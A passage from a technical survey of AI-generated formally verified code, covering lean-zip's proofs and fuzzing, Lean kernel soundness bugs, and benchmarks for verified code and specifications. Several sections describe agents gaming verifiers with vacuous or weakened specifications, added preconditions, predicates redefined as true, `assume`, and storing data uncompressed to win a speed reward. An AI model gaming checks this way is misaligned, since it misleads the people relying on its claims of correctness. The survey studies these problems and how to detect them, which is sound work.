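The project's only large piece of AI-written code is an interpreter for part of Python. The model wrote it in Rust, together with a Verus proof that it behaves like CPython, the standard version of Python. This is verified code generation in the full sense. The specification has to describe what each Python operation does, which is far more work than specifying that library code does not crash. Verus also checks the source code, so the trusted base includes the Rust compiler and the solver, which were outside it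 for the library proofs.

The project used random testing to check that the specification matches CPython, because CPython has no formal definition that a proof could compare it with. It generated more than 1.7 million Python programs and ran each one in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. Since the interpreter provably follows its specification, a disagreement most likely means that the specification differs from CPython. Random programs may rarely use the combinations of features that real ones depend on, so the agreement on a company's own Python code could be higher or lower.

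## A compression library written and proved by agents

Lean-zip is a version of the zlib compression library that Claude agents wrote in Lean, together with its proof. Anthropic's proof about zlib, by contrast, concerned existing C code. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, ran the lean-zip project, and the agents worked with little human guidance and no special tools.

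Leonardo de Moura describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. The agents wrote a readable Lean implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The final step, still under way in February 2026, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one.

### The theorem and its size limit

The main theorem says that decompressing compressed data returns the original. In simplified notation:

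```
for every data and level,
  if size(data) < 2^30
  then decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
```

The level sets how much work the compressor does to save space, and `ok` means the decompressor returned a result rather than an error. The limit of 2^30 bytes is about 1.07 billion bytes.

De Moura calls this limit a by-product of how the agents built the proof. Lean requires a guarantee that a function will finish. A simple way to provide one is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that goes down at every step, and to stop the function when the counter reaches zero. The proof must then show that the fuel never runs out too early, and the agents chose a size limit that made this provable. Nobody has proved that larger files work, but the theorem doesn't imply that they fail. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

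Later slides from Lean show a different theorem:

```
for every data, level and limit,
  if size(data) <= limit
  then decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = ok(data)
```

The caller now chooses the limit, which can be as large as the data, so the new theorem covers data of every size. The slides don't explain the change, but a limit on output is useful because a small malicious file can expand until it fills a computer's memory. Morrison, writing as kim-em in *lean-zip*, warns that the streaming functions have no such limit, so callers who handle untrusted data should track the output size themselves.

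The new theorem covers only data that fits within the limit, so it doesn't show that the limit works. A decompressor that ignored the limit would still satisfy the theorem.

### A program that does nothing also passes

As with the encryption function that returns its input unchanged, the theorem holds if `compress` and `decompress` both do nothing. Such a program can't open a zlib file or make anything smaller. Other programs satisfy the theorem too:

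| Program | Round trip works | Opens zlib files made elsewhere | Shrinks ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing in either direction | yes | no | no |
| Uses a private format | yes | no | yes |
| Puts the data uncompressed into valid zlib files | yes | yes | no |
| Proper zlib library | yes | yes | yes |

The agents also proved round-trip theorems for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method both formats use, but these have the same weakness. The proofs also cover Huffman coding and the CRC32 checksum, which are real parts of these formats.

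In de Moura's account, the link between the whole library and the real format is zlib's test suite. De Moura says passing it confirmed "behavioral equivalence", which is too strong a claim for any set of tests to support. Still, a single test that opens a file made by another program is enough to rule out the program that does nothing. Tests that only compress data and decompress it again would not rule it out.

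A theorem could make this connection for every file. Suppose someone proved that the decompressor accepts exactly the files the format allows and returns the data each one represents. By the round-trip property, the decompressor turns `compress(data)` back into the data, so `compress(data)` would have to be a valid file representing that data. The compressor would therefore be correct too.

This requires a formal description of the format. In *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, Senjak and Hofmann (2016) wrote one for DEFLATE and proved an implementation correct in the proof assistant now called Rocq. They found parts of the official standard unclear, so even for a format with a standard, somebody had to decide what the specification should be.

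Lean-zip inspired Langley to write a decompressor for a newer format, Zstandard, and to prove something more specific than a round trip. One part of a Zstandard decoder moves between numbered states. Each state stands for one symbol, and the decoder reads a few bits to choose the next state. Common symbols get more states. Langley had language models prove four facts about the function that builds the table of states:

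- the table has the right size
- each symbol has the right number of states
- every state leads only to states that exist
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there

Langley's example has 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and five of them belong to the symbol B. One leads to states 0–1, another to 2–3, and the others to 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. If these ranges left a gap, the compressor could not encode some sequences. A fast decoder relies on these facts without checking them. Several models could prove them in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of Langley's code to make the proof easier.

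Even these facts don't determine the table. They apply only when the function returns a table, so a function that always failed would satisfy them. They would also hold if the symbols were in a different order, which would garble real files. Langley used the standard's three sample tables as ordinary unit tests, and these catch both mistakes, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

### 105.8 million attempts to break it

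In April 2026 the verification researcher Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the C library, so that the agent wouldn't find out that the code had a proof and give up.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including gzip decompression, ZIP and tar extraction, and compression. It used tools that detect invalid memory accesses, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. After 105.8 million runs, it had found four inputs that caused crashes. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and one way to crash lean-zip's archive parser.

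The original C library, zlib, has not done as well. Its recent changes, listed in *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, include fixes for two memory faults. One fault, in versions going back to 1.2.8, could cause writes up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

Much of the credit for lean-zip's clean record probably belongs to the Lean language. Lean code that reads from an array normally needs either a proof that the position exists or a check when the program runs. The attacking agent, which didn't know about the theorems, also credited Lean's type system. The round-trip theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not the files an attacker sends, which no ordinary compressor would produce. An unproved Lean program might have done about as well against these fuzzers.

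### How one false number caused both faults

A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. Lean-zip's archive parser read this number and requested that many bytes from the runtime without checking whether the archive was that long. A 156-byte archive could therefore cause either fault.

If the size recorded in the archive was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the runtime tried to reserve that much memory and the program crashed. An attacker could use this to shut down a service that unpacks other people's archives. The standard `unzip` program avoids the problem by comparing the recorded size with the actual file.

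If the archive claimed the largest possible 64-bit number, the result was worse. The runtime adds 24 bytes to each request for its own records. The sum is too large for a 64-bit number, so it wraps around:

```
24 + (2^64 - 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23
```

The runtime reserved 23 bytes, too few for its own records, and then copied the file's contents past the end of that space. Only the 24 largest sizes make the sum wrap around. A uniformly random size would almost never be one of them, but fuzzers and attackers deliberately try extreme values.

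The proofs missed the crash because nobody had proved anything about the archive parser. A round-trip theorem for archives would not have helped, since lean-zip records the correct sizes in the archives it creates. The specification would have needed a rule about malicious archives, such as "never request more bytes than the file has left".

The overflow is a fault in the trusted base. The proof treats an array as a mathematical object that can't overflow, and assumes that the C++ runtime code that provides the array works. Checking the claimed size in the parser would have protected lean-zip from both attacks, but other Lean programs could still have triggered the overflow, which affected every version of Lean up to that time.

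A Lean developer soon wrote a fix for the runtime, and the fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan updated the post. Gopinathan reported no fix for the archive parser.

### The same pattern in a C compiler

Gopinathan compares this result with a 2011 study of compilers by Yang and colleagues. They generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith and looked for bugs by comparing the results from different compilers. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what a program does. They found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation steps, but found some in the front end, which the proof didn't cover.

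The CompCert result is stronger evidence that proof works. Csmith generated valid C programs, the kind of input CompCert's theorem covers, so the test could have contradicted the theorem, but it didn't. Most of Gopinathan's fuzzing tested something the round-trip theorem didn't cover. In both cases, though, the faults were in the parts without a proof.

### Whether the post's title was fair

Programmers argued online about the title of Gopinathan's post. Critics said it suggested a flaw in the proof, when both faults were in code the proof didn't cover. One compared it to finding a bug in a file that a test suite never runs and then announcing that the tests had "proved" there was no bug. Gopinathan replied that users run the whole program, so a buffer overflow in the runtime can still lose them money.

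The critics are right that the theorem was still true. But the claim in the Lean slides that the AI "proved the code correct" is broader than the round-trip theorem. Keles's advice to name the verified property would have helped here, because neither fault contradicts the narrower claim that "decompressing what this library compresses returns the original, provided Lean's runtime works".

Some critics also argued that the fault mattered less because it was in the runtime, which runs programs, and not in the kernel, which checks proofs. This distinction is usually good, since a kernel fault could cast doubt on every Lean proof, but a runtime fault can also affect what Lean appears to accept. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in the function that cuts pieces out of text, triggered when a program asks for a piece at an enormous position.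 Ilunga used it to make Lean mark a very short, nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The developers have since fixed the fault.

### Checking the checker

The kernel fault of July 2026 led to a wider effort to find and remove such errors. The kernel had failed to check one argument in a certain kind of nested definition. Ramana Kumar had used the fault to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a small example, and the developers had a fix an hour after receiving it.

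Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted the value of separate checkers because nanoda had also accepted the false proof. He knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Separate checkers therefore do help, although these mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that people were relying on.

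Lean now also comes with a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker that would let it accept a contradiction. Some circularity remains because the official kernel checked this proof. The proof also assumes that standard set theory is consistent.

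Con-leche still runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, the layer where Gopinathan found the overflow. The developers therefore wrote a Rust version, con-ron, and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's runtime is unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's, so checking a proof with both versions protects much better against such faults.

On proofs of ordinary size, these precautions take little effort because users can run the extra checkers with a single command. The precautions may still seem excessive for an agent with benign goals. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, reports not having seen an agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

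### Optimising without breaking the theorem

Proofs can also make it safer to change code. If someone proves that a fast function gives the same result as a simple one on every input, every theorem about the simple function's results also holds for the fast one. Programmers often avoid clever optimisations because they are hard to review, but with such a proof, reviewers don't have to check by hand that the two functions give the same results.

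Agents have used this approach to speed up lean-zip. Lorica reports that the agents changed the code repeatedly, that Lean rechecked the proof each time, and that a change that broke the proof was not accepted until the proof worked again. In one published benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

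The round-trip theorem allows any valid way of compressing a file, so an agent can try a new search method without having to reproduce the old output. But it also allows the agent to compress less. DEFLATE lets a program store data uncompressed, which is very fast, and an agent rewarded only for speed could do this, much as Jitskit's agent stopped storing data. The benchmark therefore has to measure output size as well as time.

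Gopinathan later gave agents a task without this freedom: FizzBuzz, a counting game that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The rules determine every byte of the output, so an optimisation can change only how the program produces it. Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, reports that agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code and that one Lean theorem covers everything the program prints on up to 64 threads.

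The program produced at least 334 GB of text a second. The best result previously reported for a human-written program was 224 GB a second on an older processor, but Gopinathan says the agents' program also beat the human one on the same machine. As with the proofs about compiled libraries, the theorem depends on a model of the processor and of Linux, and here the agents built that model themselves.

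Verified Garbage (2026) applies the same method to cryptography. Language models wrote the library in assembly for six processor families, with Lean proofs that each algorithm gives the right answer. The proofs also cover constant-time execution, which means that timing must not reveal secret data. If a program takes longer with some secret keys than with others, an attacker can measure the time and learn about the key, and an agent trying to make the code faster might well introduce such a difference.

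## Benchmarks for verified code, and an audit of what they count

Lean-zip and the FizzBuzz program show that agents can produce verified code, but not how often they succeed, because people rarely write about failed attempts. A benchmark fixes the tasks in advance, so it can measure a success rate. On small, self-contained problems, these rates rose sharply between 2025 and late 2026. But they are easy to misread, because a verifier can accept a program even if the proof establishes almost nothing about the program's output.

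### From a specification to a verified program

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a loose description in English. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 for Dafny, 2,334 for Verus and 7,141 for Lean. One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The precondition is that both lists contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the result also contains only 0s and 1s, and that its value is the sum of the two input values. The model has to write the function and a proof that it meets the specification.

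For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers rejected answers that used known ways around the proof, such as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Dafny's solver finds many proof steps automatically, which probably explains much of the difference. But about two thirds of the Lean specifications come from a collection that the other two sets don't include, so the three rates don't compare the languages on the same tasks.

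The researchers inspected a random sample of the specifications that a model had translated from one language to another, and found a handful so weak that a trivial program could satisfy them. In some cases the translation had lost a requirement, and in others the original author had left it out.

An easier task is to supply only the proof hints for an existing program. DafnyBench removes the invariants and assertions from 782 verified Dafny programs and has a model put back enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on this task rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model solved 92.7% when given Dafny's error messages over up to 20 attempts.

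Newer models do not score much higher than older ones when they have to answer without reasoning first. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off solved 24.6% of 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. The other closed American models gained at most four percentage points over their predecessors. Most of the progress since 2025 therefore seems to come from letting models reason at length and work with the checker.

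### Three skills in VeriContest

Vericoding starts from a finished specification, so it doesn't show whether the model could have written one. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, test that separately. They collected 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each problem comes with an English description, a Verus specification that experts reviewed, a Rust program that the site's own judge accepted, and a Verus proof. By supplying some of these parts and withholding others, the researchers could test one skill at a time. These are the success rates on the first attempt:

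| Task | What the model receives | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Description | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Write the specification | Description | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| Write the proof | Specification and code | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Write all three | Description | 6.8% | 3.6% |

Being exact did not make specifications easier for models to program from. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for only 77.4% of the problems when given the specification instead of the description. A common error was to copy Verus's unbounded integers, which exist only in proofs, into executable code.

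The proof scores were low partly because each model had only one attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. Ten independent attempts, without error messages, reached only 20.5%.

Five months after the benchmark appeared, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated its specifications and programs into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the collection. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof, and Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved all of the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of a sample of mostly easier theorems.

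This set-up was more permissive than the original, since the agents could run Lean as often as they liked and submit up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training. No Lean proofs of the problems existed before this project, so the Lean result is stronger evidence.

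The Lean proofs are meaningful only if the specifications were translated correctly. A conventional program translated 768 specifications, and agents rewrote the other 239. The researchers ran 658 of the translations on VeriContest's test cases, and an agent compared others with the originals. These checks found no errors, but for 178 of the specifications the agent read only a sample of 40.

### Programs that were neither proved nor refuted

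Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often a model can settle whether its own program is correct. They used two Lean benchmarks, Verina with 189 tasks and VeriBench with 153. The model wrote a program from a formal specification, and the program then had to compile and pass the task's tests. If it did, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If they all failed, it had another 50 to prove it wrong, by finding an allowed input on which the program violates the specification. Claude Opus 4.6 had these results:

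| Outcome | Verina | VeriBench |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 19.6% | 20.9% |
| Failed a test | 5.3% | 39.9% |
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 15.3% | 0.7% |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the tests, neither proved nor refuted | 59.8% | 38.6% |

Amrollahi and colleagues present the 60% as a gap in the evidence, not as the share of programs with hidden bugs. Either the programs were correct and the model couldn't prove it, or some were wrong and the model couldn't find an input that showed it. They think the first is more likely because the tasks are simple. Each answer was also limited to 4,096 tokens, which left little room for a long proof.

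Later agents have closed most of this gap on Verina. *Eureka* (2026) reports that general-purpose models proved only 10.6–19.6% of the tasks, even with 128 attempts at each. The four agent systems that revised their work using Lean's feedback all proved at least 84.7%. So Opus 4.6 left so many programs undecided mostly because it was weak at proving. The later results don't show whether those programs were correct, though. The agent in *Eureka*, for example, wrote its own programs, so it could choose ones that were easy to prove correct.

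Larger tasks are harder, but results vary by task. The best agent in *Vero* (2026) fully solved 27 of 43 tasks, each of which required the code and proofs for a project with several modules. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 proof tasks from existing Lean projects.

### Scores for writing specifications

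A model's score for writing specifications depends heavily on how researchers check the specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted every correct test output and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on only 28% of the problems. But Gemini could prove that all the correct outputs were accepted for only 30% of the specifications the researchers had written by hand. The 28% therefore mostly measures how hard the proofs were for models of late 2025.

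*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids these proofs by writing each postcondition twice in Lean. One version defines a correct answer, and the other is a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A single theorem establishes that the two agree on every valid input. Checking the specification against a thousand test cases then only requires running the program a thousand times.

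On Verina, Claude Opus 5 wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt for 78% of the tasks, and for 86% when the prompt included test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 85%, so test cases can help a model a lot when a short description leaves the meaning unclear. A much smaller model, trained with these test results as its reward, reached 84.5% without test cases in the prompt and 91.9% with them. On the researchers' own test set, which seems to be harder, Opus 5 scored 57.7% and the small model 65.7%.

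Two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and confirmed 90 as correct. All the errors were in the description of valid inputs. Proving that the two versions agree doesn't reveal a misunderstanding they share. An expert found nine such cases among the 300 test problems, which the researchers then corrected.

These results suggest that on small problems, writing the specification is now harder for models than proving the program correct. The comparison is rough because nobody has tested the newest models on every skill in one benchmark, and VeriContest's specification scores are for models from the first half of 2026.

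The two skills also interact. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires each model to verify its code against a specification it wrote itself. The researchers count a success only if that specification also covers every item on a list of requirements hidden from the model. They found that the models' own specifications were a major bottleneck, and that more detailed ones did not necessarily lead to more verified programs. A weaker specification leaves less to prove, so a system that reports only how many programs the verifier accepted will look better if its specifications are weaker.

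### Three questions about the word "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate mixes up three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification match what the person asked for?

To separate the first two, they rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny code and then translates it into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. They generated ten programs for each problem in three sets:

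| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs tied to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny still checks that such a program finishes and avoids runtime errors, but it has no requirement to compare the answer with, so it accepts this as a maximum function:

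```
method Maximum(v: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The model got this result by copying the pattern of the prompt's worked example, which was taken word for word from the earlier system. The example has a method without a postcondition, followed by a few test calls marked `expect`. Dafny assumes during verification that these expectations hold, and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people summarise such a system rather than the system itself, which was never presented as proving full correctness.

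Most of the programs were probably fine. Of all those generated for HumanEval, 92.6% passed the ordinary tests and 77.4% passed the expanded ones. The evidence that they worked came from these tests, and the 99.1% added very little to it. (Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than the rest, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval. The model may write postconditions mainly when a problem is hard, but the data can't show the reason.)

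We can infer little from the 1.9% about systems designed to prove full specifications. Vempaty and colleagues have their own system of this kind, called VCG. In an internal audit before its launch, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted did not refer to their specification.

### Fully verified programs that fail hidden tests

VCG now rejects such components. It writes the specification in a separate file, and every accepted component must have a postcondition that refers to that specification. In the Rust experiments, a program counted as fully verified only if every component met this requirement. On MBPP-Rust, a set of basic problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the LeetCode part of VeriContest.

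Vempaty and colleagues warn against assuming that the specifications were wrong, although that is the obvious explanation. The fault could also be in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The program may also have been too slow.

Breen and colleagues' results show how much speed can matter. They translated 250 competition problems into Dafny, with specifications, and their agent produced verified solutions to 56.4% of them, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. They then converted the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original contest tests. Only 38 of the 127 programs passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't limit running time, so the agent could write slow programs that were easy to prove correct,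 and the conversion to Python slowed them further. *P³* (2026) reports the same problem on Verina, where agents sometimes satisfy a specification with an exponential-time algorithm.

A second result from VCG is better evidence of weak specifications. Vempaty and colleagues took the 1,316 programs for VeriContest problems that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, and ran VeriContest's complete evaluation, which also checks the specification. Only 535 (41%) passed. Some of the rest may have failed because a model couldn't prove that two equivalent preconditions were equivalent. Still, it seems common for a correct program to be verified against a faulty specification. A weak specification does no harm while the program is correct, but verifying against it won't catch the mistake if an agent later breaks the program while making it faster.

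A larger audit, of older models such as GPT-4o, had similar results. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted as meeting specifications the models wrote themselves. Only 42.3% passed all the checks, which looked for empty specifications, wrong results on example inputs and outputs, and differences from a reference specification. About 24% failed with concrete evidence, such as an example that the specification got wrong. Another 29% failed only because Verus couldn't prove that the model's specification was equivalent to the reference, which doesn't show that they differ. The researchers also picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications and judged 36 of them to be probably defective.

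The audit also shows that acceptance rates can mislead someone choosing between systems. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its programs accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. But about 13% of AutoVerus's postconditions were true of any output, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

### Checking that the proof refers to the specification

VCG's check is simple. The specification file might define what a correct maximum is:

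```
predicate MaxCorrect(v: seq<int>, m: int)
{
  m in v && forall i :: 0 <= i < |v| ==> v[i] <= m
}
```

The check then searches the postconditions of the `Maximum` method for the name of something defined in that file. A method with `ensures MaxCorrect(v, m)` passes. The method that returns 0 and has no postcondition fails, and it would still fail with the postcondition `m >= 0`. The check takes less than ten milliseconds because it only reads the code and doesn't prove anything.

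The check can reject complete specifications and accept inadequate ones. A maximum function with the complete two-clause postcondition would fail if the clauses were written out instead of referenced by name. A method would pass if `MaxCorrect` were defined as `m >= 0`, or even as `true`. As Vempaty and colleagues describe the rule, `ensures MaxCorrect(v, m) || true` would also pass, since it contains the right name but requires nothing. The check is therefore an easy way to find proofs that accidentally no longer address their specification, but it offers poor protection against an agent that is trying to get past it.

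### Running a postcondition on right and wrong outputs

The other remedy tests the specification itself. A tool can often turn a postcondition into a small program and run it on examples. It should accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. For the list [5, 3, 7], four possible postconditions for the maximum give these verdicts:

| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 8 (wrong) |
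|---|---|---|---|---|
| m is at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| No element exceeds m | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| m is in the list | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Both of the last two | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A postcondition that accepts a wrong output is too weak, and one that rejects a right output is too strict or mistaken. If a postcondition required m to be the last element, the example above would not reveal the error, but the list [9, 4] would, because the postcondition would reject the correct output, 9.

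Xie and colleagues built a tool for this called Post2Exe and used it on VeriContest's own specifications. They got most of the wrong outputs by introducing errors into the reference programs and recording what the faulty versions returned. The typical problem has about 270 right outputs and 2,600 wrong ones. The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions in specifications that people had already reviewed. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and returns −1 for both if the number isn't there. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 because it didn't require a negative position to be exactly −1.

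Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions, and people had to review the rest by hand. It can't convert a postcondition that refers to all whole numbers, for example, because a program can't try every number.

*VerusEval* measured how much such tests miss. The researchers took specifications they had proved equivalent to the reference, made 943 small changes with known effects, and ran the examples again. The tests caught 82% of the changes overall and 80% of the 415 that weakened a postcondition. They caught none of the 72 that made a postcondition stricter, because the expected outputs all came from the reference program, which still satisfied the stricter version. Suppose a function should return the position of the largest number, and that number appears twice. If the reference program always returns the first position, a postcondition that demands the first position will pass every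 test, even though the person would have accepted either.

A benchmark has a correct program to produce the examples, but someone who asks an agent for new software usually doesn't, and would have to work out the right answers some other way. That person can still use one of Breen and colleagues' checks, which needs no right answers. The researchers tried to verify placeholder programs and programs that return a constant or empty result against their specifications, and Dafny accepted none of them. If it had accepted one, the specification would almost certainly have been too weak.

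### Stopping the agent from changing the task

Even when people supply the specification, an agent can alter it to make the proof easier. Before running Dafny, Breen and colleagues' system confirms that all the original preconditions and postconditions are still in the file. It also rejects any file containing a command, such as `assume`, that makes Dafny accept something without proof. After Dafny accepts the file, a second model checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining `MaxCorrect` so that it is always true.

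The first check alone would not stop an agent from adding a precondition. If an agent adds the requirement that the list has exactly one element, every original clause is still there, but the task is trivial. The benchmark's final evaluation is stricter and allows no changes to the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an audit that explicitly allows an agent to add assertions inside the program, because they are part of the proof, but forbids adding preconditions, because they narrow the problem.

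That audit ran during reinforcement learning, and a submission that failed it received a penalty even if the verifier had accepted it. Audit failures fell to near zero on the DafnyBench tasks, as the model largely stopped trying shortcuts that no longer earned a reward.

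## Formal specifications for 500 real software issues

Most tasks in these benchmarks are to write a short program from a description of what it should do. An issue in a real project is often just a complaint that something went wrong, and the fix has to fit into a large existing codebase. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had agents write formal specifications for 500 such issues, then tested whether the specifications helped Claude Opus 4.8 fix the issues.

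The issues make up SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half come from the web framework Django. The median fix changes seven lines in one file. An agent receives the issue and the project's code, and its patch counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. For the median issue, one test checks whether the patch fixes the bug, and about 50 others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

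### Passing patches that are wrong, and failing ones that are right

A wrong patch can easily pass a single test. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to the benchmark and found that 15.7% of 584 passing patches were wrong. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, 28.4% of 599 passing patches were wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used generated tests to find inputs on which a passing patch and the project's own fix behave differently. It also found that the benchmark skipped test files that the project's fix didn't change, which inflated the scores.

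METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches for the estimate, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers may also reject working code because it is badly written, so the estimate doesn't measure how many patches are incorrect. Unlike a human developer, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments.

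The hidden tests can also reject correct fixes. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 issues that the model o3 had not solved consistently. They judged that 59.4% of these had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

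Ma and colleagues use the project's fix and the hidden tests as their standard of correctness, so their results inherit these flaws.

### From a bug report to a theorem

In one of the 500 issues, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib reported that the axis didn't stretch to fit a histogram drawn in the "step" style, so part of the plot was cut off. Matplotlib was calculating the plot's bounds from a simplified outline that left out some of the points.

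An agent turned this report into a specification in Lean. In plain words, it says:

```
if there are no points, there are no bounds
otherwise the bounds are xmin, xmax, ymin and ymax, where
  every point lies within the bounds
  some point has x = xmin, and some point has x = xmax
  some point has y = ymin, and some point has y = ymax
```

These are the two clauses of the maximum function, applied to each side of a box. Suppose the points have heights 0, 3, 10 and 4, and the simplified outline leaves out the 10. The old code would set ymax to 4, leaving a point outside the bounds. A program that set ymax to 1,000 would satisfy the first clause but not the second, since no point has that height.

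The fix calls an existing Matplotlib function that returns the points of the outline, with or without simplification. Proving that function correct would also require proving everything it depends on. The agent instead wrote an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, that the function returns every point in order when simplification is off.

The agent then wrote the fix in Lean, as a loop that starts from the first point and widens the bounds whenever a point falls outside them. A Lean proof shows that this loop meets the specification, assuming the axiom is true. Matplotlib is written in Python, so the package includes a Python patch that makes the same change. It also includes a Lean version of the old code, which must fail verification.

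Ma and colleagues built such a package for each issue in three formal languages: Lean, Velvet (a small programming language inside Lean that uses a solver to find proofs) and Nagini (a verifier that checks Python programs against preconditions and postconditions). For comparison, they also used a specification of each issue in structured English, with sentences such as "WHEN this happens, THEN the system SHALL do that".

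### Twenty attempts to break one specification

A package had to pass thirteen checks before it entered the benchmark. The most important ones test different parts of the argument:

- The verifier must accept the new code and reject the old code.
- The verifier must also reject most versions of the new code with one small error added. Across this benchmark and a second one, it rejected 99% of about 25,000 such versions.
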